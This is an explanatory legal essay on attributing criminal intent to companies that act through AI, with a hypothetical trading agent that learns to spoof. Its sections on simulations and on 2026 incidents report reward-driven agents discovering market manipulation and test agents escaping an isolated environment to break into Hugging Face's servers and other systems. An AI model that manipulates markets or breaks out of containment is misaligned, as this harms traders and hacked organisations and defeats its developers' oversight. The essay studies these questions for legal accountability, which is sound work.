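# How should the law attribute intent when companies or people act through AI?

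## What intent means in law, and the gap that machines open

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that the law requires for an offence. Most serious crimes require both a harmful act and mens rea, as do some civil wrongs, such as fraud. *The Body Corporate* (Diamantis, 2020) illustrates the difference between the two with an extension cord. Someone who lays a cord across a floor causes injury if another person trips over it and is hurt, but he is to blame only if he knew, or should have known, that people might pass by.

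For a long time, courts could assume that whoever committed an act had a mind, and the difficulty was finding out what that person had been thinking. Companies don't fit that assumption, so courts dealt with them through attribution, which means legal rules that count one actor's conduct or state of mind as another's. AI strains this approach because companies now leave decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose their own steps in carrying out a task (the term implies no legal status). When an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, it may be that nobody did it deliberately.

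### The levels of fault

American criminal law commonly sorts states of mind into four levels. The list comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 for state legislatures to copy. The Code has no legal force of its own, but its provisions on fault have been its most significant influence on American criminal law, according to England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*. The levels, from the gravest down, are:

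- Purpose: the person wants the result, or in the Code's words it is his "conscious object". A man sets fire to his neighbour's shed because he wants it gone.
- Knowledge: the person is practically sure of the result, whether or not he wants it. A man burns down his own shed for the insurance money, knowing that the neighbour's shed, which shares a wall with it, will burn too.
- Recklessness: the person consciously ignores a serious and unjustifiable risk. A man builds a bonfire beside the neighbour's shed on a dry, windy day, thinks about the sparks, and lights it anyway.
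- Negligence: the person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice. A man lights the same bonfire and the sparks never cross his mind.

Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, ranks below all of these. A driver with a broken speedometer usually has to pay the speeding fine even if he honestly believed he was under the limit. The Code confines strict liability mostly to minor offences, which it calls violations. New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a state statute modelled on the Code, also requires one of the four levels for murder, felonies and misdemeanours but not for violations.

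Purpose, knowledge and recklessness are subjective standards, which depend on what the defendant actually thought or wanted. Negligence is an objective standard, which depends on how a reasonable person would have acted, whatever the defendant thought. Under the Code, negligence is criminal only if the failure to see the risk is a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. The Code also treats a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not.

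The level matters for guilt because each offence has a minimum. If a statute punishes only those who burn a building on purpose, the man with the bonfire is not guilty under it, however foolish he was. Proof of a higher level always satisfies a lower one, and where a statute specifies no level, the Code sets the minimum at recklessness. The level also affects punishment. The same death can be murder, manslaughter or negligent homicide, depending on the killer's state of mind. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay say criminal law uses intent to allocate blame, by separating deliberate wrongdoing from accident and fitting the sanction to the blame. They cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat theft of government property as a strict liability offence. In civil law, intentional wrongs bring broader liability, fewer defences and punitive damages.

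Nobody can observe a state of mind, so courts infer it from conduct and circumstances. Gervais and Nay point out that persistence and adaptation to obstacles have always supported an inference of purpose, and that AI systems now behave this way. Such behaviour is evidence of a human defendant's state of mind, but it is unclear what can be inferred from it in a program.

### How companies come to have states of mind

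American courts at first treated companies as unable to think. In 1852 the Missouri Supreme Court remarked that a bank has "no mind, heart or soul to be put into motion by malice". Diamantis recounts that when courts began to convict companies, they did so only for strict liability offences, which require proof of an act but not of intent. To attribute an act to a company, they borrowed the civil law rule of respondeat superior, which makes a company liable for what its employees do in the course of their work.

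The Supreme Court extended the rule from agents' acts to their knowledge and purposes in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad had given illegal rebates on shipping, an offence that required purpose or knowledge, and its shareholders objected that a conviction would violate due process. The Court upheld the conviction, mainly on public policy grounds. It reasoned that a company profits from the transaction and can act only through its agents, so their knowledge and purposes may count as the company's own. Today, the rule requires that the employee act within the scope of the job and with some intent to benefit the company. The employee's rank doesn't matter, so even a junior clerk's guilty mind can be attributed to the company.

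Under the identification doctrine, English law traditionally held a company guilty only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" committed the offence. Convicting large companies was therefore hard, because their directors rarely handle the transaction in question. Parliament has loosened the test in two stages. Since 26 December 2023, a company can be guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's note *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. Since 29 June 2026, the same has applied to all offences, provided that the manager acts within the actual or apparent scope of his authority, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their function, not their title. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists people who play a significant role in decisions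 about the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, and people who actually manage those activities. The reform allows more people's guilt to count as the company's, but a human must still commit the offence.

Some American courts have also treated a company as knowing what its employees collectively know. Suppose a bank must report cash withdrawals above $10,000. One clerk knows a customer took out $6,000 in the morning, and another knows he took out $6,000 in the afternoon. Neither knows the total passed the limit, but under this approach the bank does. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved such reasoning in a case about unreported withdrawals. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) compares the company under this doctrine to a distributed information system. Pooling employees' knowledge works better than pooling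 their purposes, because two innocent aims do not combine into a guilty one. Pooling also shares an assumption that Perrier observes in the traditional doctrines, that a firm can know only what its human agents know. He thinks AI has made this assumption doubtful.

### A trading program that learns to spoof

Suppose a firm that trades futures sets up a self-learning program and gives it one instruction, to maximise profit. The program tries out actions and receives a score based on the money it makes. It comes to favour whatever raised the score, and after a while it starts spoofing.

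Spoofing means placing orders to buy or sell with the intent to cancel them before they are filled. For example, a trader who owns some contracts places large orders to buy more, slightly below the best current price. Other traders take the orders for real demand and bid the price up. The spoofer keeps moving his orders to stay close to the market price without being filled, then sells his contracts at the higher price and cancels the buy orders.

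US law bans spoofing alongside two other trading practices, each with its own level of fault. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* (2024) bans trading that "violates bids or offers" (buying above the lowest available price, for instance), trading that shows "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly execution in the closing period, and spoofing, which it defines by the "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In guidance of May 2013, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, said that the first violation requires no intent, the second requires at least recklessness, and spoofing requires something "beyond recklessness", so accidental, negligent or reckless trading does not count as spoofing. The CFTC does not require an intent to manipulate the market, and a single instance of spoofing is enough. Knowingly violating the ban is a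 felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

An experiment supports the idea that a program could learn to spoof unprompted. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, simulated a stock market with about a thousand artificial traders and added a learning agent rewarded for its trading gains, less a small fee for each request to the exchange. When the agent could only buy, sell or wait, it earned about $400 a day on average. Byrd then let it place and cancel standing orders as well, without steering it towards spoofing, and its average profit rose to between roughly $24,000 and $121,000, depending on the size of the orders. A separate program that Byrd had trained to recognise spoofing scored the agent's behaviour 0.755 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.842 for a strategy he had written by hand to spoof.

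Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, report a related result for price manipulation in general. Their agent had to start and finish with no holdings, so it could profit only from its own effect on the price. It found profitable manipulations without a model of the market, but failed when prices were very volatile. Both experiments took place in simulated markets, so they don't show how often AI agents discover manipulation on real exchanges.

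The example has three versions, which differ only in what the people at the firm did and thought:

- Version A: an engineer built the program to spoof.
- Version B: nobody wanted spoofing, but the firm skipped testing.
- Version C: the firm tested the program carefully, and it happened anyway.

The difference between the last two matters in practice because precautions exist. When Byrd used his spoofing detector to correct the agent during training, its spoofing score fell below 0.1 and it still earned around $20,000 a day.

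### The argument in five steps

Applied to the example, the existing rules lead to the following argument.

1. The offence requires purpose or knowledge. For spoofing, somebody must have intended to cancel the orders.
2. The program has no state of mind that the law recognises. In the *Model Penal Code* a "person" is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association, and a program is none of these.
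3. No employee had the required state of mind. The staff wanted profit and did not know how the program was making it.
4. So the company is not liable. It has only the states of mind that it gets from its employees, and none of theirs will do.
5. Yet the company would be liable if an employee had done the same.

The analysis of Version A ends at step 3. The engineer had the purpose, acted within the scope of his job and meant to benefit the firm, so respondeat superior makes the firm liable. Under the English rule for senior managers, the outcome would depend on his position or on whether someone more senior was involved. In Version B, the people at the firm were reckless if they thought of the danger and ignored it, and negligent if they never thought of it. On the CFTC's reading, neither is enough for spoofing, though recklessness could be enough if the program disrupted the closing period.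 In Version C, there may be no fault at all. The careless firm and the careful firm therefore both escape the spoofing ban. Byrd similarly, but more tentatively, concludes from the same guidance that inadvertent spoofing by a learning agent may not currently be a violation.

Step 5 makes this result a problem. Byrd remarks that it seems impossible for a human trader to spoof inadvertently, so a trader who placed and cancelled the same orders by hand would have great trouble denying intent. His intent would count as the firm's, even if the firm had trained and supervised him well. Many people find it hard to accept that replacing him with a program should remove the liability. Their reaction reflects the principle of parity, which holds that a company should be treated alike whether it acts through employees or algorithms.

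Parity alone does not show which of the two cases the law gets wrong. Diamantis reports that most commentators consider the American rule already too harsh on companies, because it holds them responsible for low-level clerks and rogue employees. He argued in *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016) that respondeat superior produces results that conflict with every major theory of what criminal law is for. The contrast is also smaller in England, where the senior manager rule would not make a company guilty of a junior trader's spoofing.

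There are three main answers to the argument, each aimed at a different step. Some people would keep looking for a human with the required state of mind. They doubt step 3, because someone may have foreseen the spoofing, or noticed it and let the program run. Diamantis disputes step 4. He denies that a company's states of mind can come only from its employees, and would have the law treat the program's decisions as the company's own intent. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that programs have no intentions. They would change step 1, so that the law judges the people behind the machine by whether they took reasonable care instead of by their intent.

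## Looking for a human who had the intent

The first answer is to keep the present rule. If a court finds nobody behind the machine who had the required state of mind, people who take this view accept an acquittal.

Their case rests on what a conviction means. Joe Morissette, a scrap dealer, took rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range in Michigan and sold the metal for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge told the jury that this was no defence. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Morissette v. United States*, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the link between crime and intention is "no provincial or transient notion". He accepted that legislatures may punish without proof of fault in regulatory matters such as food safety, where penalties are usually small and a conviction, unlike one for theft, does little harm to a reputation.

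The legal scholar Henry Hart argued in 1958 that the community's moral condemnation distinguishes a criminal penalty from a civil one. A criminal fine and an award of damages may cost a company the same amount, but only the fine is a judgment that the company did something wicked. If courts convict when nobody did anything wicked, the public has less reason to take convictions seriously.

This gives defenders of the present rule a reply to step 5. They can argue that a firm whose trader spoofs by hand is answering for a human wrongdoer, while a program that spoofs unprompted involves no wrongdoer, which is the difference that matters most in criminal law. On this view, harm without a guilty mind belongs to civil law and regulation, which can compensate victims and require precautions without proof of intent. At a Senate hearing on AI agents in September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul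 Ohm named state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive trade practices as two such routes. He also wants Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### Programs that follow their programmer's rules

Looking for a human who had the intent works well when a human chose the machine's rules. In 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia used two programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large orders on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. He made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the verdict in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

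Coscia's programs cancelled the orders automatically, so prosecutors had to find his intent in the programs' design. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, as soon as one of them was partly filled, or once the small orders had gone through. This account fitted the trading records from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where about 36% of Coscia's small orders were filled, against 0.08% of his large ones. Many honest traders also place orders that cancel themselves under certain conditions, but they want those orders to trade if the conditions are right, whereas Coscia's large orders were built to avoid trading.

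The statute requires an intent to cancel at the time of the order, but Coscia made no decision when the programs placed each order. The court could treat his earlier plan as the intent behind each order because the programs only carried it out.

Singapore's Court of Appeal used the same method in a civil case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault left its order book nearly empty, and a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because it had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. But two programs had made the contracts, and no human at either firm knew about them at the time.

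The majority therefore considered what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known and intended when he wrote the program. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program had too little market data. The majority asked whether he had foreseen that only a mistaken buyer would pay that price and had meant to profit from the mistake. They found that he had not, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked how an honest and reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

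The majority relied on the program being deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. But a self-learning program can also be deterministic once its training ends, even though nobody chose the rules it follows. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had picked the fallback price himself, whereas the firm's staff in Versions B and C of the trading example picked nothing comparable.

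### Bathaee's objection

The lawyer Yavar Bathaee made the best-known case against tracing in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). Bathaee argued that conduct and explanations, the usual evidence of intent, are of little use with a self-learning system. The developer supplies a goal and some data, and the system finds its own way to the goal, so nobody can infer the method from an instruction to make money. Inspecting the system may not help either, because what it has learned is spread over a great many numbers, not set out as a strategy in a line of code. Bathaee called systems weak black boxes if they allow a rough ranking of the inputs that mattered, and strong black boxes if they don't allow even that.

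He saw the same problem with causation. Courts commonly limit liability to harms that a person could have foreseen, and a developer may not be able to foresee what a system will learn. Replacing intent with negligence would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Bathaee proposes a sliding scale based on how closely people supervise the system and how well they can explain it. If a human checks each recommendation from a system he understands, ordinary tests of intent still work, since his choices show what he wanted. If the system acts autonomously and nobody can explain it, the person who deployed it should be liable for carelessness in deploying, testing or monitoring it. In intermediate cases, relying on an unexplained system for an important decision counts against the person who did so. Bathaee rejects strict liability for all AI, which he fears would deter smaller developers, and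 opposes rules requiring every system to be transparent.

Bathaee therefore gives up the search for intent at the autonomous end of his scale. Courts could not adopt that part of the scale for spoofing on their own, because they cannot convict on a lower level of fault than the statute requires. His emphasis on opacity also applies less now, because today's agents often write out plans and messages in plain language, and investigators can sometimes read what an agent was trying to do. But these records describe the agent's plan, and tracing requires evidence of a human's plan.

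### The break-ins of 2026

Several real incidents have now tested this. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack, as cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing, Meta reported one such case, and Google made a similar disclosure. OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government health website, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to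 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

The companies described the break-ins as unintended results of testing, and there is no sign that anyone told the agents to enter another network. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) recounts a thought experiment Ohm suggested at the Senate hearing, which was to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the long reports on the Hugging Face incident. Ohm said the result would read like an indictment that includes a confession. The thought experiment applies step 5 of the argument to a case with real victims.

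The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offences apply to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Justice Department policy adds that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. An employee who learns of a break-in from the logs a week later does not meet that test. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not look to the Act in its current form to address these incidents. Kiran Raj, another former official, told Tucker that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

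Prosecutors might instead rely on recklessness. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the department has statutes for a company that is reckless in testing its agents. The hacking law offers little help, because its offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. It does not cover a company that was only reckless about the access, for example by ignoring an obvious risk of escape.

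Recklessness could matter more under other laws. Many states make it a crime to recklessly put people in danger of death or serious injury, so a company might face that charge if its AI agents disabled a hospital's systems and staff had consciously ignored the risk. Stealing data from a software company would not support that charge. The hacking law lets victims sue for their losses, but it excludes claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so claims of carelessness have to rely on other laws.

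Some lawyers think the disclosures have changed what companies can be said to know. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argued to Johnson that only the first company could plead surprise. He would treat the next break-in as at least knowing, because after several incidents the whole industry knows what its models can do. The argument is persuasive for recklessness, because a company that has read the reports and runs the same kind of test without better containment is consciously taking a risk. It is weaker for knowledge, which requires being practically sure of the result. If agents break out in a handful of runs among thousands, nobody starting a particular run is practically sure it will end in a break-in. Similarly, a contractor on a long tunnel may be nearly certain that some worker will get hurt, but courts do not usually say that he knowingly injured the one who does.

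Prosecutors have shown little interest in testing these points. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who build models to commit crimes, which would exclude all the disclosed cases. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, was broader, saying the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Mills reported on 13 October that California's attorney general had opened an inquiry into OpenAI and that no one had filed criminal charges. Senator Josh Hawley had also begun a congressional investigation. By the end of September, OpenAI was also facing a civil lawsuit over its agents' attacks, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026). A civil court could order compensation without deciding whether a crime took place.

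### Who acted: *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Under the hacking law, a court must find that somebody accessed a computer before it asks who intended a break-in. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, addressed the question of access on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose AI agent can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sued under the hacking law. The court decided that when the agent visits the site for a user, the user "accesses" it, not Perplexity. According to the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the agent itself cannot break the hacking law, but its user might.

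The ruling decides who acted but not who intended what. It concerned a preliminary injunction, early in the case, and binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit. Most importantly, Comet's users had asked the agent to go to Amazon, so the court's reasoning may not extend to an agent that breaks into a system nobody mentioned.

If it does extend, the consequences depend on who was running the agent. OpenAI was running its own models when they entered Hugging Face's servers, so it would count as the user. That would help a prosecutor prove the act but would not supply the missing intent. If a customer's agent broke into a system unprompted, the customer would be the one who had accessed it, perhaps unknowingly. The developer, who is more likely to know what the model can do, would be less exposed to liability. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*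 that it is still unclear whether the blame should fall on the company that built a model or the business that used it.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the law to make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley's office announced the bill on 1 October 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

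The most detailed account of the states of mind the bill requires comes from a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. According to the report, an operator is liable if he knows that his agent will recklessly cause hacking damage. This wording is puzzling because it seems to attribute the recklessness to the agent. The drafters may have meant that the operator must act knowingly or recklessly. A developer is liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

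"Should have known" is a negligence standard. A developer could therefore commit a crime under the bill without intending a break-in or even thinking of one, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Two days before the announcement, Hawley had described a stricter test, speaking of "reckless" design by makers and reckless deployment by users, Roll Call reports. Under a recklessness test, prosecutors would have to find someone at the company who saw the danger and ignored it. Under the test that 葉 describes, they would largely not need to find a guilty human mind, because they could convict a company whose staff never saw the danger if reasonable developers would have.

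Reports also differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had. A day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they had announced plans to do so. It was still a proposal in mid-October. Even if the bill passed, a new offence could not apply to the break-ins of summer 2026, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them.

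### The three versions of the trading program

In Version A, an engineer built the program to spoof. The firm is guilty because the engineer's plan is the intent behind each order, as Coscia's plan was in his case. A self-learning program would change only the evidence. If the engineer had trained it by rewarding orders that moved the price and were then cancelled, the reward formula could be evidence of that intent, as Park's testimony was against Coscia.

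Version B, where the firm skipped testing, depends on details that only an investigation would uncover. A manager may have seen the pattern of cancelled orders in the trading records and let the program run. From then on he knew what it was doing, and a prosecutor could argue that he had adopted its strategy. Or the staff may have skipped testing because they suspected what they would find. American courts treat such wilful blindness as knowledge, but under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Supreme Court patent case, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. If the staff were merely lazy or rushed, they were not wilfully blind, and the firm is not guilty of spoofing.

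This outcome exposes a weakness in tracing that would exist even if the software were easy to understand. The warnings that later prove knowledge come from tests and monitoring, so a firm that tests its program, finds the spoofing and runs it anyway can be convicted, while a firm that never checks is usually safe. Defenders of the present rule can answer that regulators should require the tests. Firms registered with the CFTC, for instance, already have a duty to supervise their trading diligently, and the regulator can penalise a breach without proving that anyone meant to spoof. How well this works depends on which firms the duty covers and how often the regulator enforces it.

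In Version C, where the firm tested carefully, a court looking for a human with intent would find nobody to blame. Defenders of the present rule think acquittal is correct, since the staff did what anyone could fairly ask of them. But the traders who bought at inflated prices have still lost money, and the firm keeps its profit unless the traders or a regulator can recover it on a ground other than intent.

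## Treating the machine's decisions as the company's own intent

Under the rule of respondeat superior, the law takes a company's states of mind only from its employees. If no guilty human is found, a court therefore cannot ask what the company itself intended through its program. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, calls the rule a shortcut, because a company has no mind until the law defines one, and lawmakers could have looked for it in the company's data systems or decision procedures instead. Since judges brought the rule into corporate law, he thinks judges can extend it.

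### From a notebook to a company

The theory behind his proposal comes from "The Extended Mind" (1998), a paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and finds that it is on 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, simply recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They treated the notebook as part of Otto's mind, unlike an ordinary reference book, because he always carries it, finds entries easily, trusts them without checking, and accepted them as true when he wrote them down.

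*The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis 2020) applies this idea to companies. If a person's mind can include a notebook or a calculator, a company's mind can include the systems that store its information and make its decisions. The law should therefore sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. A bank whose database added up a customer's withdrawals would know the total even if no clerk had seen it. Perrier has since tried to turn the theory into formal measures of what a company knows.

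Philosophers still dispute the original thesis. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, for example, object that relying closely on a tool doesn't make it part of a person's mind. Courts would not have to settle this dispute, because the proposal concerns ascribed intention, meaning intention that the law attributes to an actor without proof that the actor had it.

The analogy is weaker for purpose than for knowledge. A database resembles Otto's notebook fairly closely. But Otto had accepted what he wrote in his notebook, while nobody at the trading firm in Versions B and C accepted spoofing as a strategy. The firm only chose to rely on the program and keep the profits. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that amounts to accepting the program's methods.

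### How a court would apply the rule

In *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, Diamantis argues that if a company uses algorithms "to fulfill employee roles", the law should attribute to it the same states of mind as a company whose employees behave the same way. A court would infer the state of mind from the pattern of conduct, whether people or software produced it.

For the trading program, a court would treat the order records as if a human trader had produced them and infer what he intended. If the records resembled Coscia's, with large orders that almost never traded, the court would find that the firm intended to cancel the orders. It would reach this finding in all three versions of the example.

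The comparison is harder when no human could behave as the program does. No human trader places thousands of orders a second, and many legitimate trading programs cancel most of their orders. A human trader can also explain, for example, that he cancelled an order because the price had moved against him. A firm would have to support such an explanation from the program's records, and it might not be able to if it is unclear why the program cancelled.

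### Does the law reward hasty automation?

Diamantis also argues that the present rule gives companies a bad incentive. Safe algorithms take years to build and test, and companies should introduce them gradually, with trials and corrections. But if a company escapes liability by replacing an employee with a program, it gains from making the change early. Diamantis adds that companies may even automate work that would not otherwise be profitable to automate.

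The evidence that companies use algorithms to avoid liability is thin. Mihailis Diamantis said in a 2021 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter (*Mihailis Diamantis on the Disappearing Victims of Corporate Crime*) that he knew of no company memo proposing algorithms as a way to avoid prosecution. He maintained that companies do use them to avoid liability, and compared this with the long practice of reclassifying employees as independent contractors, which saves on benefits and limits liability. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), he went further, writing that some corporations "have already discovered this legal loophole" and are automating quickly to limit their risk.

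Companies have other reasons to automate, mainly lower wage bills, so fast automation does not show that they fear prosecution. They can also be sued for carelessness whether a person or a program does the work. The incentive is easier to see in Version B, where skipping the tests helps protect the firm from conviction.

### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Diamantis told Corporate Crime Reporter that the case was a "leading contender" as an example of a company escaping prosecution because no individual was to blame. He said the prosecutor reportedly could not find an Uber employee with the state of mind for manslaughter. In March 2019, the county attorney who reviewed the case announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Uber had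 settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

Prosecutors did eventually charge Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat to monitor the car. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

The crash is therefore an imperfect example of an offence without a guilty human. Prosecutors considered the Uber employee at the wheel criminally negligent, and under the broad federal version of respondeat superior, her negligence could have counted as the company's. The possible charges did not require purpose or knowledge either, since manslaughter requires only recklessness and negligent homicide only negligence.

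The case is better evidence that the most junior person involved can end up with the blame. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The software's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board also criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised the people monitoring its cars. Diamantis notes that lapses of attention among such monitors are natural and predictable.

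### Algorithms as employees

Most offences require an act as well as a state of mind, so a court must also find that the company acted. Diamantis took up this problem in 2021. Companies answer for their employees' acts because they control the employees and benefit from their work, and he argues that the same reasons apply to algorithms. He requires both control and benefit because either alone would cover too much. A shop may benefit from its bank's fraud-detection software but be unable to correct it. A security company that seizes a hacker's program to shut it down controls the program but doesn't run it for gain.

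*Employed Algorithms* turned the two requirements into a definition of employment. A company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. If the algorithm then causes criminal or civil harm, the company would be liable as if a human employee had caused it. Ohm's thought experiment, in which readers replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", would in effect become the legal test.

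The trading firm would easily meet both requirements if it built and ran the program itself. *Who Pays for AI Injury?* (Diamantis, 2020) links control to a company's ability to design, monitor and modify an algorithm. A company can have that ability even if the algorithm does something it forbade, which could weaken any argument by OpenAI that it had lost control of the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers. Cases are harder when one company writes the software, a second uses it and a third owns the hardware, because two of them might have substantial control and draw substantial benefits.

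In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, Brady objects that the comparison with employees goes too far. Respondeat superior requires an employee who intends to benefit the company, and an AI system has no such intent in the human sense. Brady would treat AI as part of the company itself, shaped by the company's data and incentives, rather than as a rogue employee. Diamantis can reply that his test depends on whether the company benefits, not on what the algorithm intends. But treating an algorithm as an employee doesn't give it a state of mind, so to convict the trading firm of spoofing, a court would still need Diamantis's earlier rule for inferring intent from conduct.

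In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) set out criteria for rules that hold people or companies responsible for an algorithm's harms. Such a rule should produce good outcomes, have a realistic chance of adoption and promote good programming values, such as explainability. He concluded that most available models fail, but hoped their shortcomings would point to "a more promising alternative".

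His own proposals meet these criteria only in part. They give victims a defendant who can pay, and give companies a reason to watch their software. Judges could adopt them without waiting for Congress, at least in civil cases. Adoption is less likely in criminal cases, because American courts tend to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The proposals do little directly to promote explainability, since a company would be just as liable for the same behaviour whether its program was opaque or fully understood.

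### Reading intent from a company's systems

The Australian law professor Elise Bant has developed a related theory called systems intentionality. In *Catching the corporate conscience*, she argues that companies show their intentions through the systems, policies and practices they adopt. People come and go, so a company needs settled methods to act consistently, and those methods have a purpose. A court can therefore examine a system and work out what the company intended by it, even if software runs the whole process. Bant draws on Diamantis's account of the extended mind, but she argues that a company's systems actually embody its intention, not just that the law should treat them as if they did.

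The two theories could lead to different verdicts on the trading firm. Under Diamantis's rule, the firm's intent depends on what the program did, so testing makes no difference. Under Bant's theory, a court can consider the whole system, including the testing. In Version C, the firm's careful checks would be evidence that its system was meant to prevent spoofing. In Version B, the firm made no such checks, and if the program spoofed for months, a court might regard spoofing as one of the firm's practices. The court would still have to explain why running a profit-seeking program without checks shows an intent to spoof rather than carelessness.

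Bant's theory has had some success in Australia. In 2021, a royal commission in Victoria that investigated the operator of Melbourne's casino adopted her analysis alongside the broader idea of corporate culture, although the commission was a public inquiry and not a court.

In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), the High Court of Australia upheld a finding that a training college had acted unconscionably. The college had removed two safeguards from its enrolment system, despite the risk that recruiters would sign up unsuitable students and leave them in debt. The decision supports examining a company's systems for signs of wrongdoing. However, a senior executive knew of the risk, and unconscionable conduct does not require proof of intent. The court therefore did not decide whether a company can intend something that none of its managers had in mind.

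### Pricing algorithms that match without contact

Parity does not always create liability. Diamantis thinks the law should investigate harms such as competing retailers' algorithms settling on the same high prices. If people planned the pricing, existing law is enough. Diamantis describes a case in which poster sellers on Amazon Marketplace agreed to fix their prices by software. One seller's program undercut the cheapest competitor outside the scheme, and the other's matched the first seller's price. Prosecutors charged executives because the software was only carrying out their agreement.

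Algorithms may also reach high prices without any such plan. The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues simulated markets in which simple learning programs set prices without communicating. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war.

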